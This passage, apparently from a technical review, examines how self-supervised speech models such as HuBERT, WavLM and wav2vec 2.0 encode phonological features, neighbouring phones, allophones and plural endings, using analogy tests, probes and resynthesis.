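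$$\cos(\mathbf{r}_{[b]},\mathbf{r}_{\text{other}}) < \cos(\mathbf{r}_{[b]},\mathbf{r}_{[p]}+\mathbf{r}_{[d]}-\mathbf{r}_{[t]}) < \cos(\mathbf{r}_{[b]},\mathbf{r}'_{[b]})$$

holds for the averages, with no overlap between their 99% confidence intervals. The success rate is the share of sets that pass.

| Representation | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
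| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

On TIMIT, the scores for HuBERT and WavLM come from the last layer, and the score for wav2vec 2.0 comes from a middle layer. About 68% of the VoxAngeles analogies include a phone that is absent from the English recordings, so WavLM's phonological vectors work well beyond the sounds of its training language.

The speech models' advantage over acoustic features depends on whether the vectors come from complete recordings, as in the scores above, or from isolated phones. When the team cut out each phone's audio and processed it alone, MFCCs reached 67% on TIMIT and 50% on VoxAngeles, better than wav2vec 2.0 in the table. The team suspects that isolating the phones helped MFCCs because it normalised the loudness of each phone separately. The speech models did worse on isolated phones, which suggests that they need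 the surrounding speech to form these vectors.

The success rate is also a lenient measure. The computed vector only has to be closer to [b] than an average wrong phone is, and [p], [d] and [t] are all plosives like [b]. Suppose that all four vectors have length 1, that any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and that [b] has an average similarity of 0.2 to other phones. The difference between [b] and [p] is then at right angles to the difference between [d] and [t], so the two pairs share no voicing direction. Yet the computed vector has a similarity of $0.6/\sqrt{1.8} \approx 0.45$ to [b], which is above 0.2, so the analogy counts as a success.

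In a stricter test, Choi and colleagues checked whether the difference between two phones was more similar to other differences in the same features than to differences between mismatched phones. The speech models again did better than the acoustic features, but the models' scores usually peaked in the middle layers instead of the last one.

Resynthesis provides further evidence for common directions. The team trained a vocoder, a network that turns WavLM's last-layer vectors back into audio. For each of eight features, they then calculated a phonological vector by subtracting the mean vector of phones without the feature from the mean vector of phones with it. In 3,000 utterances, they scaled one of these vectors by a factor between −5 and 5 and added it to the frames of a single phone.

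The resulting audio changed acoustically in the expected direction for all eight features. Adding more of the voicing vector to [b] made voicing start earlier, until it extended into the silence before the burst. The rounding vector lowered the resonances of [i], as rounding the lips would, although English has no rounded version of [i]. The changes were mostly gradual, so the vectors seem to represent degrees of voicing or rounding. The same procedure with MFCCs had little or no effect on the relevant acoustic measurements.

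### Three phones in one vector

These vectors describe the phone to which a frame belongs. In their paper on position-dependent subspaces, published a month later, Choi and colleagues propose that the same frame also contains phonological vectors for the phones on either side. In symbols, the proposal amounts to

$$\mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{m} + \sum_f a_f^{-1}\,\mathbf{v}_f^{-1} + \sum_f a_f^{0}\,\mathbf{v}_f^{0} + \sum_f a_f^{+1}\,\mathbf{v}_f^{+1}$$

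where $\mathbf{r}$ is the frame's vector, $\mathbf{m}$ is a constant vector, and $f$ runs over the features. The superscripts −1, 0 and +1 stand for the previous, current and next phone. The number $a_f^{-1}$ is 1 if the previous phone has feature $f$ and 0 if it does not, and $\mathbf{v}_f^{-1}$ is the vector for that feature in that position.

To calculate the vector for "the previous phone is voiced", the team took the central frame of each current phone, sorted these frames by whether the previous consonant was voiced, and subtracted one mean from the other:

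$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{voice}}^{-1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{r} \mid p^{-1}\text{ is voiced}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{r} \mid p^{-1}\text{ is voiceless}\right]$$

If voicing had the same vector in every position, it would be impossible to tell from the sum which phone was voiced. The table illustrates this with the two consonants at a word boundary. It gives the amount of voicing in a frame of the second consonant, first using one direction for both positions, then using a separate direction for each.

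| Phrase | Consonants | One shared direction | Separate directions (previous, current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *this talk* | [s] [t] | 0 | (0, 0) |
| *this dog* | [s] [d] | 1 | (0, 1) |
| *his talk* | [z] [t] | 1 | (1, 0) |
| *his dog* | [z] [d] | 2 | (1, 1) |

If a model used the same direction for the voicing of the current phone and the previous one, *this dog* and *his talk* would get the same score, because [sd] and [zt] each contain one voiced phone. The model could give the previous phone half the weight of the current one, so that the two phrases would score 1 and 0.5. But if voicing is a matter of degree, a weakly voiced [d] after [s] could also score 0.5. Separate directions for the two phones avoid this ambiguity.

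### Finding the neighbours in a central frame

The team first checked that the arithmetic works on single frames, because averaging a whole phone could mix in information from frames near its edges. In both corpora, vectors from the central frame alone supported about as many analogies as averages over the phone, and often more.

They then applied the analogies to neighbouring phones, still using only the central frame of the current phone. For example, the frame of a sound after [d], minus one after [t], plus one after [p], should resemble one after [b]. These analogies worked for the previous and next phones, especially in the later layers, but almost never for phones two positions away.

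The reverse experiment tested whether frames from the surrounding phones contain information about a given phone. In WavLM, the success rate was high throughout the phone, lower in the adjacent phones and near zero beyond them. HuBERT had a similar pattern on TIMIT but a weaker one on VoxAngeles, and wav2vec 2.0 did poorly on both. The acoustic features succeeded only near the phone itself, but they supported few analogies even there, so their failure in adjacent phones is weak evidence that coarticulation contributes little.

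### What right angles can show

Choi and colleagues calculated vectors for four vowel features and four consonant features at five positions, from two phones before the current one to two phones after it. In the last layer of WavLM, vectors for different positions were nearly orthogonal. Similarities between vectors for the same position were much stronger, whether positive or negative, and followed the same pattern at all five positions. For example, the vectors for high and low vowels pointed in opposite directions, while those for nasality and voicing were similar. The vectors were longest for the current phone, shorter for its neighbours and shortest for phones two positions away.

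Directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly orthogonal. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes that in $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ to a fixed one. For a Large model's 1,024-dimensional vectors, that is about $\pm 0.03$.

The typical similarity between unrelated directions is probably higher in practice because speech models do not use all their dimensions evenly. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this with a score that roughly gives the proportion of dimensions used evenly. Across models and layers, it ranged from almost 0 to 0.18. At a score of 0.18, a 768-number vector behaves as if it had about 138 dimensions, and unrelated directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.09.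 At a score of 0.02, that similarity would be about 0.26.

Similarities are higher within a position, so the measure can detect related features, and the low values across positions are not simply a failure of the method. But part of this contrast follows from how the features are defined. No vowel is both high and low, so tokens that count towards the "high" vector count against the "low" one. These two vectors would point in partly opposite directions even if each token had random numbers in place of the model's vector. Random numbers would also make the vectors for different positions nearly orthogonal, because labels for different positions are much less related.

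The most informative comparison is between vectors for the same feature in different positions. If the model used one voicing direction for all phones, these vectors would be nearly parallel. The individual similarities in WavLM's last layer are evidence against that. For other layers and models, the team reports averages, which were always higher within positions than across them. Of the 780 pairs among the 40 vectors, 60 count as "within position" because they share both a position and a class (vowel or consonant). Only 80 of the other 720 pairs compare the same feature in two positions. If those 80 averaged 0.3 and the rest averaged 0.03, the average over all 720 would still be only 0.06.

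Correlations between neighbouring sounds complicate the calculation further. English consonants in a cluster often agree in voicing, as in *cats* ([ts]) and *dogs* ([gz]). Suppose the current consonant is voiced 70% of the time after a voiced consonant but only 40% of the time after a voiceless one. The mean difference for the previous phone then includes 0.3 times the voicing vector of the current phone. If the previous consonant is voiced half the time, the mean difference for the current phone also includes about 0.3 times the voicing vector of the previous phone. If the true vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the calculated vectors will have a similarity of about 0.55. Because this bias raises the similarity, the low similarities are more convincing evidence of near-orthogonality.

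But the same correlations could produce a "previous phone" vector even in a model whose frames contain information only about the current phone. Some phones follow nasals more often than others do, so the frames after nasals would have a different mean because they come from a different mixture of phones. The resulting vector need not resemble any of the eight vectors for the current phone, since phones differ in many other ways. Choi and colleagues averaged over all current phones. Comparing tokens of [t] after voiced consonants with tokens of [t] after voiceless ones, and repeating this for every other phone, would remove the problem.

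Analogies for phones two positions away almost never succeed, yet the mean differences still give these phones distinct directions. Choi and colleagues suggest that the success rate underestimates the information in a frame because a single frame mixes many components. Averaging can also detect effects that are too small to matter in individual tokens. Suppose a feature of a phone two positions away shifts the current vectors by 0.2 standard deviations along some direction. With 10,000 tokens in each group, the random error in the mean difference would be only about 0.014 standard deviations, so the shift would be clear. But a classifier using that direction would label only about 54% of individual tokens correctly. To confirm that the mean differences for distant phones reflect a real effect, researchers could check whether these vectors are longer than ones calculated from shuffled labels.

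An untrained network would be another useful baseline. Mohamed and colleagues studied whether phonetic and speaker information occupy orthogonal directions by removing the main speaker directions one by one and measuring how much of the variation between phones remained. This measure gives more weight to directions that carry more variation. All the trained models scored high, but the last layers of an untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high. Applying the measure to the previous and current phones in both trained and untrained networks would show how much of their separation comes from training.

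A model can keep two features apart without making their vectors orthogonal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear probes can recover features whose vectors point in almost the same direction, unless the lengths of the vectors and probes are limited. The most important finding for the proposal is therefore that the same feature has clearly different directions in different positions, whether or not the angle between them is exactly 90 degrees.

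### Where one phone ends and the next begins

If a frame has separate directions for the current and next phones, information about a phone must move from the next-phone direction to the current-phone direction as that phone begins. Choi and colleagues looked for this change in the last layer of WavLM, using TIMIT. At each phone boundary, they measured how similar the boundary frame and each of the five frames on either side were to the relevant phonological vectors.

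At a boundary between a voiceless and a voiced consonant, for example, frames before the boundary should be similar to the vector for "the next phone is voiced", and frames after it to the vector for "the current phone is voiced". The average similarity curves for the two vectors crossed at the annotated boundary. The same happened at the end of a phone, where information moved from the "current phone" vector to the "previous phone" vector. The team concludes that the model organises context by phones rather than by fixed stretches of time, such as the windows Meng and colleagues used to measure effective context.

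WavLM could produce a similar average if it represented the sound 80 milliseconds ahead, regardless of phone boundaries. The "next phone" signal for a voiced phone of 80 milliseconds, roughly the average length, would then fade just as the phone began, because the model would already be representing the sound after it. For a phone of 160 milliseconds, the signal would last until halfway through. Comparing short and long phones would therefore distinguish this explanation from one based on phone boundaries.

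Averages can also hide what happens in individual recordings. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* reports that average word vectors follow a circular path in both trained and untrained HuBERT. In individual recordings, only the trained model's path is regular enough to locate word boundaries well.

Choi and colleagues also plot a complete sentence, in which the similarities often change in steps at phone boundaries. These steps support their interpretation more directly than the averages do. But every TIMIT speaker reads that sentence, so the recordings used to calculate the vectors probably contain its phone sequence hundreds of times. Readers can make the same plot for their own recordings with the team's *Orthogonal Subspace Demo*.

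### Why the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 differ

Phonological analogies work best in the last layer of HuBERT and WavLM, but in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0. Choi and colleagues found that the cosine similarities between vectors all approached 1 in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0, which makes it hard to distinguish one phone from another.

In the masked-audio test, the vectors for hidden and intact speech similarly grew more alike up to the last layer in HuBERT and WavLM, but only up to a middle layer in wav2vec 2.0. Choi and colleagues suggest that filling gaps encourages a model to represent the phones on both sides, since coarticulation makes each sound a clue to its neighbours. The test does not establish this link, because the vectors would also become more alike if later layers discarded details that are hard to infer from the surroundings, such as the exact loudness of a sound, without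 adding information about neighbouring phones.

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in both their training objective and the source of their targets. HuBERT uses iterative refinement, in which each new round of training starts over with labels from the previous round's model, while wav2vec 2.0 learns its targets in a single run. To separate these factors, *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) compares the original HuBERT with a version that uses the wav2vec 2.0 objective, both trained for one and two rounds on the same labels.

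They measured the information in each layer with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a vector's numbers that correlate most strongly with a set of labels. After one round, the correlation with phoneme identity fell sharply beyond layer 9 with either objective. After two rounds, neither version had such a drop. The correlation with word identity peaked at about 0.60 after the first round and 0.66 after the second, when it also fell much less in the last layers. Speaker information, by contrast, dropped markedly in the last layers of the second-round models.

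Longer training did not explain the difference. Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, as many as two rounds of HuBERT combined, and its layers still resembled those of a first-round HuBERT. A third round of HuBERT training further increased the correlation with words but hardly changed the correlation with phonemes.

Huo and Dunbar suggest that the middle layers learn abstract categories and the last layers convert them into the form of the training targets. First-round HuBERT targets are clusters of acoustic features, so the last layers must recover acoustic details that do not match phonemes. In the second round, the targets come from a trained model's middle layer and are already more abstract. The same reasoning fits wav2vec 2.0, whose targets come from its convolutional output. It could also explain the masked-audio result, since the acoustic details of a masked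 sound are harder to infer than its phoneme.

The experiment used Base models and did not measure information about neighbouring phones, so applying its results to the Large models in the analogy tests is an inference. HuBERT's success rate fell from 94% on English to 45% on other languages, while WavLM's stayed above 90%. Refinement cannot explain this difference, because both models learn from refined labels. WavLM's training also included spontaneous speech and artificially added noise, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

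### Segmenting and recognising phones

Phonological vectors can also serve as a simple phone recogniser. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, calculated a vector for each feature from WavLM's last layer and used it to score every frame of a recording:

$$m_{t,f}=\frac{4}{\lambda_f}\left(\mathbf{r}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}_f-\alpha_f\right)$$

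Here $\mathbf{r}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}_f$ measures how far frame $t$ lies in the direction of feature $f$. The constant $\alpha_f$ is the midpoint between the average for phones with the feature and the average for the rest, and $\lambda_f$ is the distance between those averages. A typical frame with the feature therefore scores 2, and a typical frame without it scores −2. The scores for all features over time form the activation map.

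To identify a phone, the system converts the scores in its central frame to values between 0 and 1 and picks the phone in PanPhon whose features have the highest average value. It can recognise phones that never occurred in the training data, because it only needs a list of their features. To find boundaries, it looks for rapid changes in the map and changes in a mel spectrogram.

The system also uses information about the previous phone. A linear regression estimates that phone's features from the current frame. Just after a boundary, the estimate should match the frames before the boundary better than it matches the current frame. The table shows how each kind of evidence affects the R-value, a measure of segmentation quality that is 100 for perfect boundaries.

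| Evidence for boundaries | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between adjacent frames | 79.2 | 66.1 |
| Plus changes over longer intervals | 77.6 | 72.7 |
| Plus estimates of the previous phone | 78.7 | 73.3 |
| Plus changes in the mel spectrogram | 80.0 | 75.1 |

The gain from the previous phone is small, about 1 point on TIMIT and 0.6 on VoxAngeles, but it shows that a linear calculation can extract useful information about the preceding sound from a single frame.

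On TIMIT, the best fully fine-tuned version of WavLM was better at segmentation than the activation map (89.6 against 80.0). The activation map had the higher average (72.0 against 69.2) on seven other sets of recordings, which included foreign accents, speech disorders and other languages. All of these systems learned from TIMIT alone. The activation map lost hardly any accuracy when Bharadwaj and colleagues used only 18 TIMIT utterances, less than a minute of speech.

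It was less successful at recognising phones. The team used an error rate that penalises confusing similar phones, such as [p] and [b], less than confusing very different ones. On TIMIT the rate was 22.9, compared with 7.2 for the best fine-tuned model. Most of the errors came from poor segmentation. With hand-marked boundaries, the rate fell to 11.1 on TIMIT and 8.4 on VoxAngeles. The VoxAngeles rate was 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for those that do not.

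The segmentation system missed 57% of the TIMIT boundaries between two vowels or between a vowel and an approximant such as [w]. The team suspects that the model's activations change more gradually at these boundaries, as the sounds themselves do.

### Whether the model uses these directions

All these methods show that an outside observer can recover information about neighbouring phones, but not that the model's later layers rely on it. Even in the resynthesis experiment, only a separately trained vocoder processed the altered vectors, so the experiment shows what the vocoder can use.

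Information can be present in a model without having much effect on its output. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested whether four audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, could use tone of voice to distinguish questions from statements, or one emotion from another. In 8 of 11 combinations of model and task, the internal vectors clearly contained the correct category. Yet in 7 of the 11, the models' answers relied less on the tone of voice than on a written description of it. Adding the direction for a category to the internal vectors made the models more likely to choose that category, as predicted, but it did so whether or not the category was correct.

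Momeni and colleagues also used their edits to a small word-repeating network to test an account in which each position has its own subspace. That account predicted the effects of the edits less well than the one with rotating directions. Edits also failed more often when the new word would break the sound patterns of English, so the network's code for order depends partly on which sequences are common. The result does not contradict the proposal of Choi and colleagues, because these positions are places in a word, whereas the directions in WavLM are relative to the current frame. But it shows that an account based on separate subspaces can seem plausible and still describe a network's behaviour less well than an alternative.

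A comparable experiment on HuBERT could remove the direction for "the previous phone is voiced" from a middle layer and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting masked frames. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of text models, provides a suitable control. It compares changes along a meaningful direction with equally large changes along random ones, which are nearly orthogonal to it in a space of 2,048 dimensions. If removing the voicing direction harmed HuBERT's predictions much more than removing random directions with similar amounts of variation, that would be evidence that the model uses information about the previous phone.

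## Whether models separate a phoneme from the sound that realises it

A model that has learned phonemes as categories should represent two different sounds alike when they belong to the same phoneme. The English words *peak*, *speak* and *beak* can test this. The *p* in *peak* comes with a puff of air ([pʰ]) and the *p* in *speak* does not ([p]), but linguists usually assign both to /p/. The *b* in *beak* belongs to /b/, but it sounds much like the *p* in *speak*. A model that sorts sounds by their acoustics should therefore group the *p* in *speak* with the *b* in *beak*, while a model with a category for /p/ should group it with the *p* in *peak*.

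Davidsen-Nielsen, in *English Stops After Initial /s/*, measured how similar these stops are to /b/, /d/ and /g/. Two English and two American speakers recorded words such as *spear*, *sty* and *scold*. Davidsen-Nielsen cut out the [s] and played the rest to 32 listeners, who heard a word with /b/, /d/ or /g/ 92% of the time, such as *beer* for *spear*. Even with the [s] left in, 42% of responses to "Thanks, Stan, that'll be all" had *Dan* in place of *Stan*. The time from the stop's release to the vowel, averaged over lip, tongue-tip and tongue-back stops, is also similar in words like *speak* and words like *beak*.

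| Example | Usual phoneme | Release and puff of air |
|---|---|---|
| *peak* | /p/ | 80 ms |
| *speak* | /p/ | 20 ms |
| *beak* | /b/ | 30 ms |

Linguists usually assign the stop in *speak* to /p/, but this is partly a convention. No two English words differ only in having /sp/ or /sb/, so *speak* could equally be /sbiːk/, and Davidsen-Nielsen argues that this analysis is legitimate. Grouping the stop with the one in *beak* would therefore not be an error for a model. Grouping it with the one in *peak* would be more informative, because the similarity of the sounds would not explain that grouping.

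The same result could arise without a category for /p/. The stop in *speak* follows [s] and the stop in *beak* does not, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting the [s].

*Generative Adversarial Phonology* (2020) describes a network that learned to produce raw audio resembling recordings of English words with and without an initial [s], such as *speak* and *peak*. In the words it invented, the puff of air after a consonant like [p] was shorter when [s] came before it, as in real English words. The network had therefore learned where each variant of the consonant occurs, but it could have done so without treating the variants as one category.

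### Probing *peak*, *speak* and *beak*

Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, looked for the phoneme category itself. They compared three versions of HuBERT Base, one trained on English audiobooks, one trained on audio other than speech, and one untrained, with random initial weights. They used an 80-band log mel spectrogram as the acoustic baseline. The recordings came from a database of one speaker reading 26,793 English words and 9,592 invented words, each in isolation. For each stop consonant, the team averaged the model's vectors over only that stop's frames.

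They then trained two linear probes on the same stops, with different groupings.

| Probe | One class | Other class |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | *peak* | *speak*, *beak* |
| Phonemic | *peak*, *speak* | *beak* |

Martin and colleagues repeated this with /t/ and /d/ and with /k/ and /g/, and averaged the results. They also gave both probes another class of decoys, to keep the phonemic probe from simply detecting [s]. For the lip consonants, these were the second sounds of words like *sky*, *stay*, *slow*, *small*, *snow* and *sweet*. A probe that labelled everything after [s] as /p/ would get all of these wrong.

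The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of another. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The team calculated it for each pair of classes and took an average weighted by how common the classes were.

With the full vectors, both probes scored close to chance at the start of the network, and their scores rose quickly over the next few convolutional layers. Scores dipped in the last convolutional layer, then were almost perfect in the transformer layers of both trained models. In the untrained model's transformer layers, scores were far lower but still above chance. The near-perfect scores could hide differences between the models, and between the phonetic and phonemic groupings.

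### Reducing the vectors to 16 dimensions

HuBERT's vectors also contain information about whole words, which could help a probe classify a stop even if the vectors don't encode phoneme categories. Martin and colleagues therefore tried to isolate the part of the vectors that describes individual sounds. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and kept only the first $d$ directions.

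To choose $d$, they used four other probing tasks as controls. A good set of sound-level vectors should distinguish consonants from vowels, and stressed vowels from unstressed ones. It should not reveal whether the sound four positions before a vowel is a consonant or a vowel, or the same for the sound four positions after it. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the AUC scores on the tasks that should succeed, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ the scores on those that should fail, the best $d$ maximises

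$$S_d=\sum_{\ell}\left(P_1+P_2-N_1-N_2\right)$$

where the sum runs over the layers $\ell$. Since the peak–speak–beak results play no part in this formula, the team could not have picked the number of dimensions that gave the answer they wanted. The procedure selected 16 dimensions for the speech-trained and untrained models and 8 for the model trained on other audio. The spectrogram kept all 80.

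With the reduced vectors, scores were no longer at ceiling, and the speech-trained HuBERT scored higher than the other two models. In its late convolutional and early transformer layers, the phonemic probe did better than the phonetic one. In later layers, the phonetic probe improved relative to the phonemic one. Martin and colleagues suggest that these layers favour phonetic detail because it helps more in predicting a hidden 20-millisecond frame.

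They conclude that HuBERT derives abstract phoneme distinctions before the first transformer layer. But a convolutional frame depends on only 25 milliseconds of audio, so the convolutional layers can't relate a stop to an [s] much earlier in the word. Whatever separates *speak* from *beak* in these layers must be in the sound of the stop or in a remnant of the [s] at its edge. The spectrogram results fit this explanation, since the second-to-last convolutional layer showed about the same distinctions as the spectrogram. The transformer layers could combine the stop with its context into a category, but the phonemic probe lost its advantage there.

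Martin and colleagues raise a related doubt. The untrained model and the one trained on other audio also did better with the phonemic grouping than with the phonetic one. The team had expected the opposite, because neither model had learned from a corpus of speech. They suggest that the speaker may pronounce the stops of *speak* and *beak* less alike than most people do. The phonetic probe would have to put two rather different sounds into one class, which would lower its score.

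Davidsen-Nielsen's measurements show how this could happen. The two American speakers voiced /b/, /d/ and /g/ to some extent, whereas the two English speakers often did not, and all four pronounced the stops after [s] without voicing. For a speaker who voices /b/, detecting voicing alone would separate *beak* from both *speak* and *peak*, which matches the phonemic grouping. The experiment used recordings from only one person, so it can't show how much of the result depends on such habits. Martin and colleagues recommend repeating it with many speakers and take the small difference between the two probes as a sign that some confounds remain.

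### Whether the decoys block the shortcut

The decoys prevent a probe from relying on [s] alone, but a probe can still combine "after [s]" with "stop made with the lips". Suppose a model's vectors contain just three numbers, for aspiration, a preceding [s] and a lip stop. A linear probe could use these scores:

- /p/: 2 × aspiration + 2 × preceding [s]
- /b/: lip stop
- decoy: 3 × preceding [s] − 3 × lip stop

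| Sound | Vector | /p/ score | /b/ score | Decoy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in *peak* | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Stop in *speak* | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop in *beak* | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| [k] in *sky* | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The highest score is correct every time, even though the vectors contain no code for /p/. The vector for the stop in *speak* is closer to the one in *beak*, from which it differs in one number, than to the one in *peak*, from which it differs in two. The category exists only in the probe, which learned it from the labels. Real vectors can contain the information a probe needs to do this, since a frame in a transformer layer has separate directions for features of the current and previous sounds. The decoys therefore remove the simplest form of the shortcut but not this one.

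The phonemic task is also easier than it seems because its score combines different words. If vectors separated *peak* perfectly from *beak* but didn't distinguish *speak* from *beak* at all, and words like *peak* made up 80% of the /p/ class, the AUC for /p/ against /b/ would still be 0.9 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5). Averaging in two perfect scores against the decoys, with equal weights, would raise it to about 0.97. A separate score for *speak* against *beak* would be more informative.

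A stricter experiment would train a probe only on words like *peak* and *beak*, then apply it to *speak*. The training words have no [s], so the probe could not learn to use one. With the three-number vectors above, it would rely on aspiration and classify the stop in *speak* as /b/, just as Davidsen-Nielsen's listeners did when the [s] was missing. If the probe chose /p/ from a real model's representations, the model itself would have represented the stops in *speak* and *peak* similarly. The spectrogram would again be a necessary baseline, in case the speaker's voicing was enough to identify the stop as /p/. An ABX test could check the same thing without a probe, by measuring whether the stop in *speak* lies closer to the one in *peak* or the one in *beak*.

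### One ending with three pronunciations

A second test uses word endings. The English plural ending sounds like [z] in *dogs*, [s] in *cats* and [ɪz] in *dishes*, and the ending of verbs such as *runs* and *jumps* follows the same pattern. Linguists usually analyse all three as one underlying /z/ whose pronunciation depends on the preceding sound. These variants differ more than allophones do, because /s/ and /z/ are separate phonemes elsewhere in English, as in *ice* and *eyes*. To group the variants, a model would have to ignore a difference that distinguishes other words.

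Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, tested this with analogies in wav2vec 2.0 Base. They averaged the frames of each word into one vector and checked, for example, whether

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{shirts}}-\mathbf{r}_{\text{shirt}}+\mathbf{r}_{\text{cheese}}\approx\mathbf{r}_{\text{cheeses}}$$

The test words were 753 nouns and 52 verbs whose endings were unambiguous. For each analogy, the team sorted 334,008 recorded words by their distance from the computed vector and noted the rank of the nearest correct one, with 0 as the best rank. When a random pair of words replaced *shirt* and *shirts*, the average rank was 94,306.

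They ran the same test on vectors adapted for word recognition. A linear projection reduced each frame from 768 numbers to 32, while wav2vec 2.0 itself stayed fixed. The training data were 100 hours of speech with word labels, and the loss for a frame was

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\left(0,\;m+d(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}^{+})-d(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}^{-})\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the projected frame, $\mathbf{z}^{+}$ a frame from another recording of the same word, $\mathbf{z}^{-}$ a frame from a different word, $d$ the cosine distance and $m$ a margin. The loss is zero when $\mathbf{z}$ is closer to $\mathbf{z}^{+}$ than to $\mathbf{z}^{-}$ by at least $m$. The procedure treats *lip* and *lips* as unrelated words, so the labels do not indicate that they differ by the same plural ending as *dog* and *dogs*.

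Analogies worked much better than chance at every layer, and best around layers 8 and 9. At layer 8, the original vectors depended strongly on the variant of the ending. *Exist* and *exists* helped find *lips*, which also ends in [s], but were much less useful for finding *daughters*, which ends in [z]. After the projection, ranks were similar whether or not the endings matched.

The projection also made nouns and verbs more interchangeable. Using a noun pair to predict a verb, or the reverse, worsened the average rank by 34.7 places with the original vectors and by 7.1 after the projection. The projection reduced the average rank from 6.7 to 1 for real noun endings and from 76 to 8.4 for "false friends", pairs such as *beside* and *besides* or *though* and *those* that have the right final sound but are not a word and its inflected form. The projected vectors therefore share a pattern of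 sounds more than a grammatical ending.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the original vectors retain information about variants, and that training for word recognition erases much of it. The retained information is consistent with the allophone clusters that Choi and colleagues found. The training never changed wav2vec 2.0, so the information is lost only from the 32 projected numbers. A linear projection can't create information, so the original vectors must already have contained the pattern the variants share, alongside details that distinguished them.

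Averaging over words might have favoured the projection, which learned to make all frames of a word similar. The team therefore repeated the analysis with vectors for single sounds, subtracting the vector for the /t/ of *shirts* from the one for its final [s]. The results were very similar.

The analogies don't show whether the vectors follow the rule that chooses [s], [z] or [ɪz]. A vector meaning only "add a hissing sound" would also lead from *lip* to *lips*, since English has no word [lɪpz] to compete with it. Gauthier and colleagues therefore used 35 sets of words in which the form that follows the rule and the form that breaks it are both real words. From *bay*, the analogy could lead to *bays*, which follows the rule, or to *base*, which breaks it by having [s] after a voiced sound. The projected vectors led to the words that follow the rule far more often, and for most sets they always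 did.

All the rule-following words in this test end in [z], so a vector that always added [z] would also pass. Gauthier and colleagues reply that the same vectors find words ending in [s] and [ɪz] about equally well. But those words have no competitor that differs only in the ending, so adding [z] to *lip* might still lead to *lips*. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the projected vectors treat [s] and [z] endings alike, but weaker evidence that they encode the rule for choosing between them.

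A related change occurs in recognisers fine-tuned on transcripts. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final layers shift from the sound a speaker produced towards the one the speaker intended.

### When phoneme categories emerge in training

If phoneme categories are more abstract than sounds, we might expect a model to learn them later. Three studies from 2026 tested copies of models saved at different stages of training. Tanibata and colleagues compared phoneme identity with properties that are easier to read from the audio. The table gives F1 scores for the best layer, and the training steps for HuBERT include both rounds of training.

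| Property | After 100 steps | HuBERT, 650,000 steps | wav2vec 2.0, 650,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone boundaries | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| High or low pitch for the speaker | about 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Position of word stress | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Phoneme identity | about 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Unlike phoneme identity, phone boundaries were nearly as easy to find at the start of training as at the end. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the less abstracted a property is from the acoustic signal, the earlier it is learned. They acknowledge that the comparison partly reflects the tasks, because chance accuracy is much lower for a probe choosing among 38 phonemes than for one choosing between two options.

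The layer where phonemes were easiest to identify also changed, from the fifth after 250,000 steps of HuBERT's first round to the ninth after the same number of steps in the second. The rounds differ only in their targets, so the targets must have caused this shift. The average phoneme score of layers 10 to 12 rose from 0.61 at the end of the first round to 0.74 at the end of the second, while layers 1 to 3 barely changed. This agrees with Huo and Dunbar's finding that a second round preserves phoneme information in the last layers.

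de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, followed more levels of language in six models trained on 831 hours of Dutch. They measured how well tokens of 37 Dutch phones formed separate clusters, using recordings of one speaker, and ran similar tests for syllables, words and grammar. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, similarity to acoustic features reached its maximum first. Phones, syllables and words followed as a group, and grammatical structure came last. In second-round HuBERT, the different levels developed more in parallel.

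The baseline was a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on sounds other than speech. The speech-trained model overtook it after about 10,000 steps on most measures, about 25,000 on parts of speech and 50,000 on sentence structure. De Heer Kloots and colleagues think the order may depend mainly on timescale. Phones are shorter than words, and words are shorter than sentences, so a model may simply learn to combine information over longer and longer stretches. Some measures of word meaning also developed before the measure of word form, which would be surprising if models always learned less abstract properties first.

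Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how vowels are arranged relative to one another. They looked for a linear map $B$ that makes distances between vectors match differences in pronunciation:

$$\lVert B(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)\rVert^2\approx d_{ij}$$

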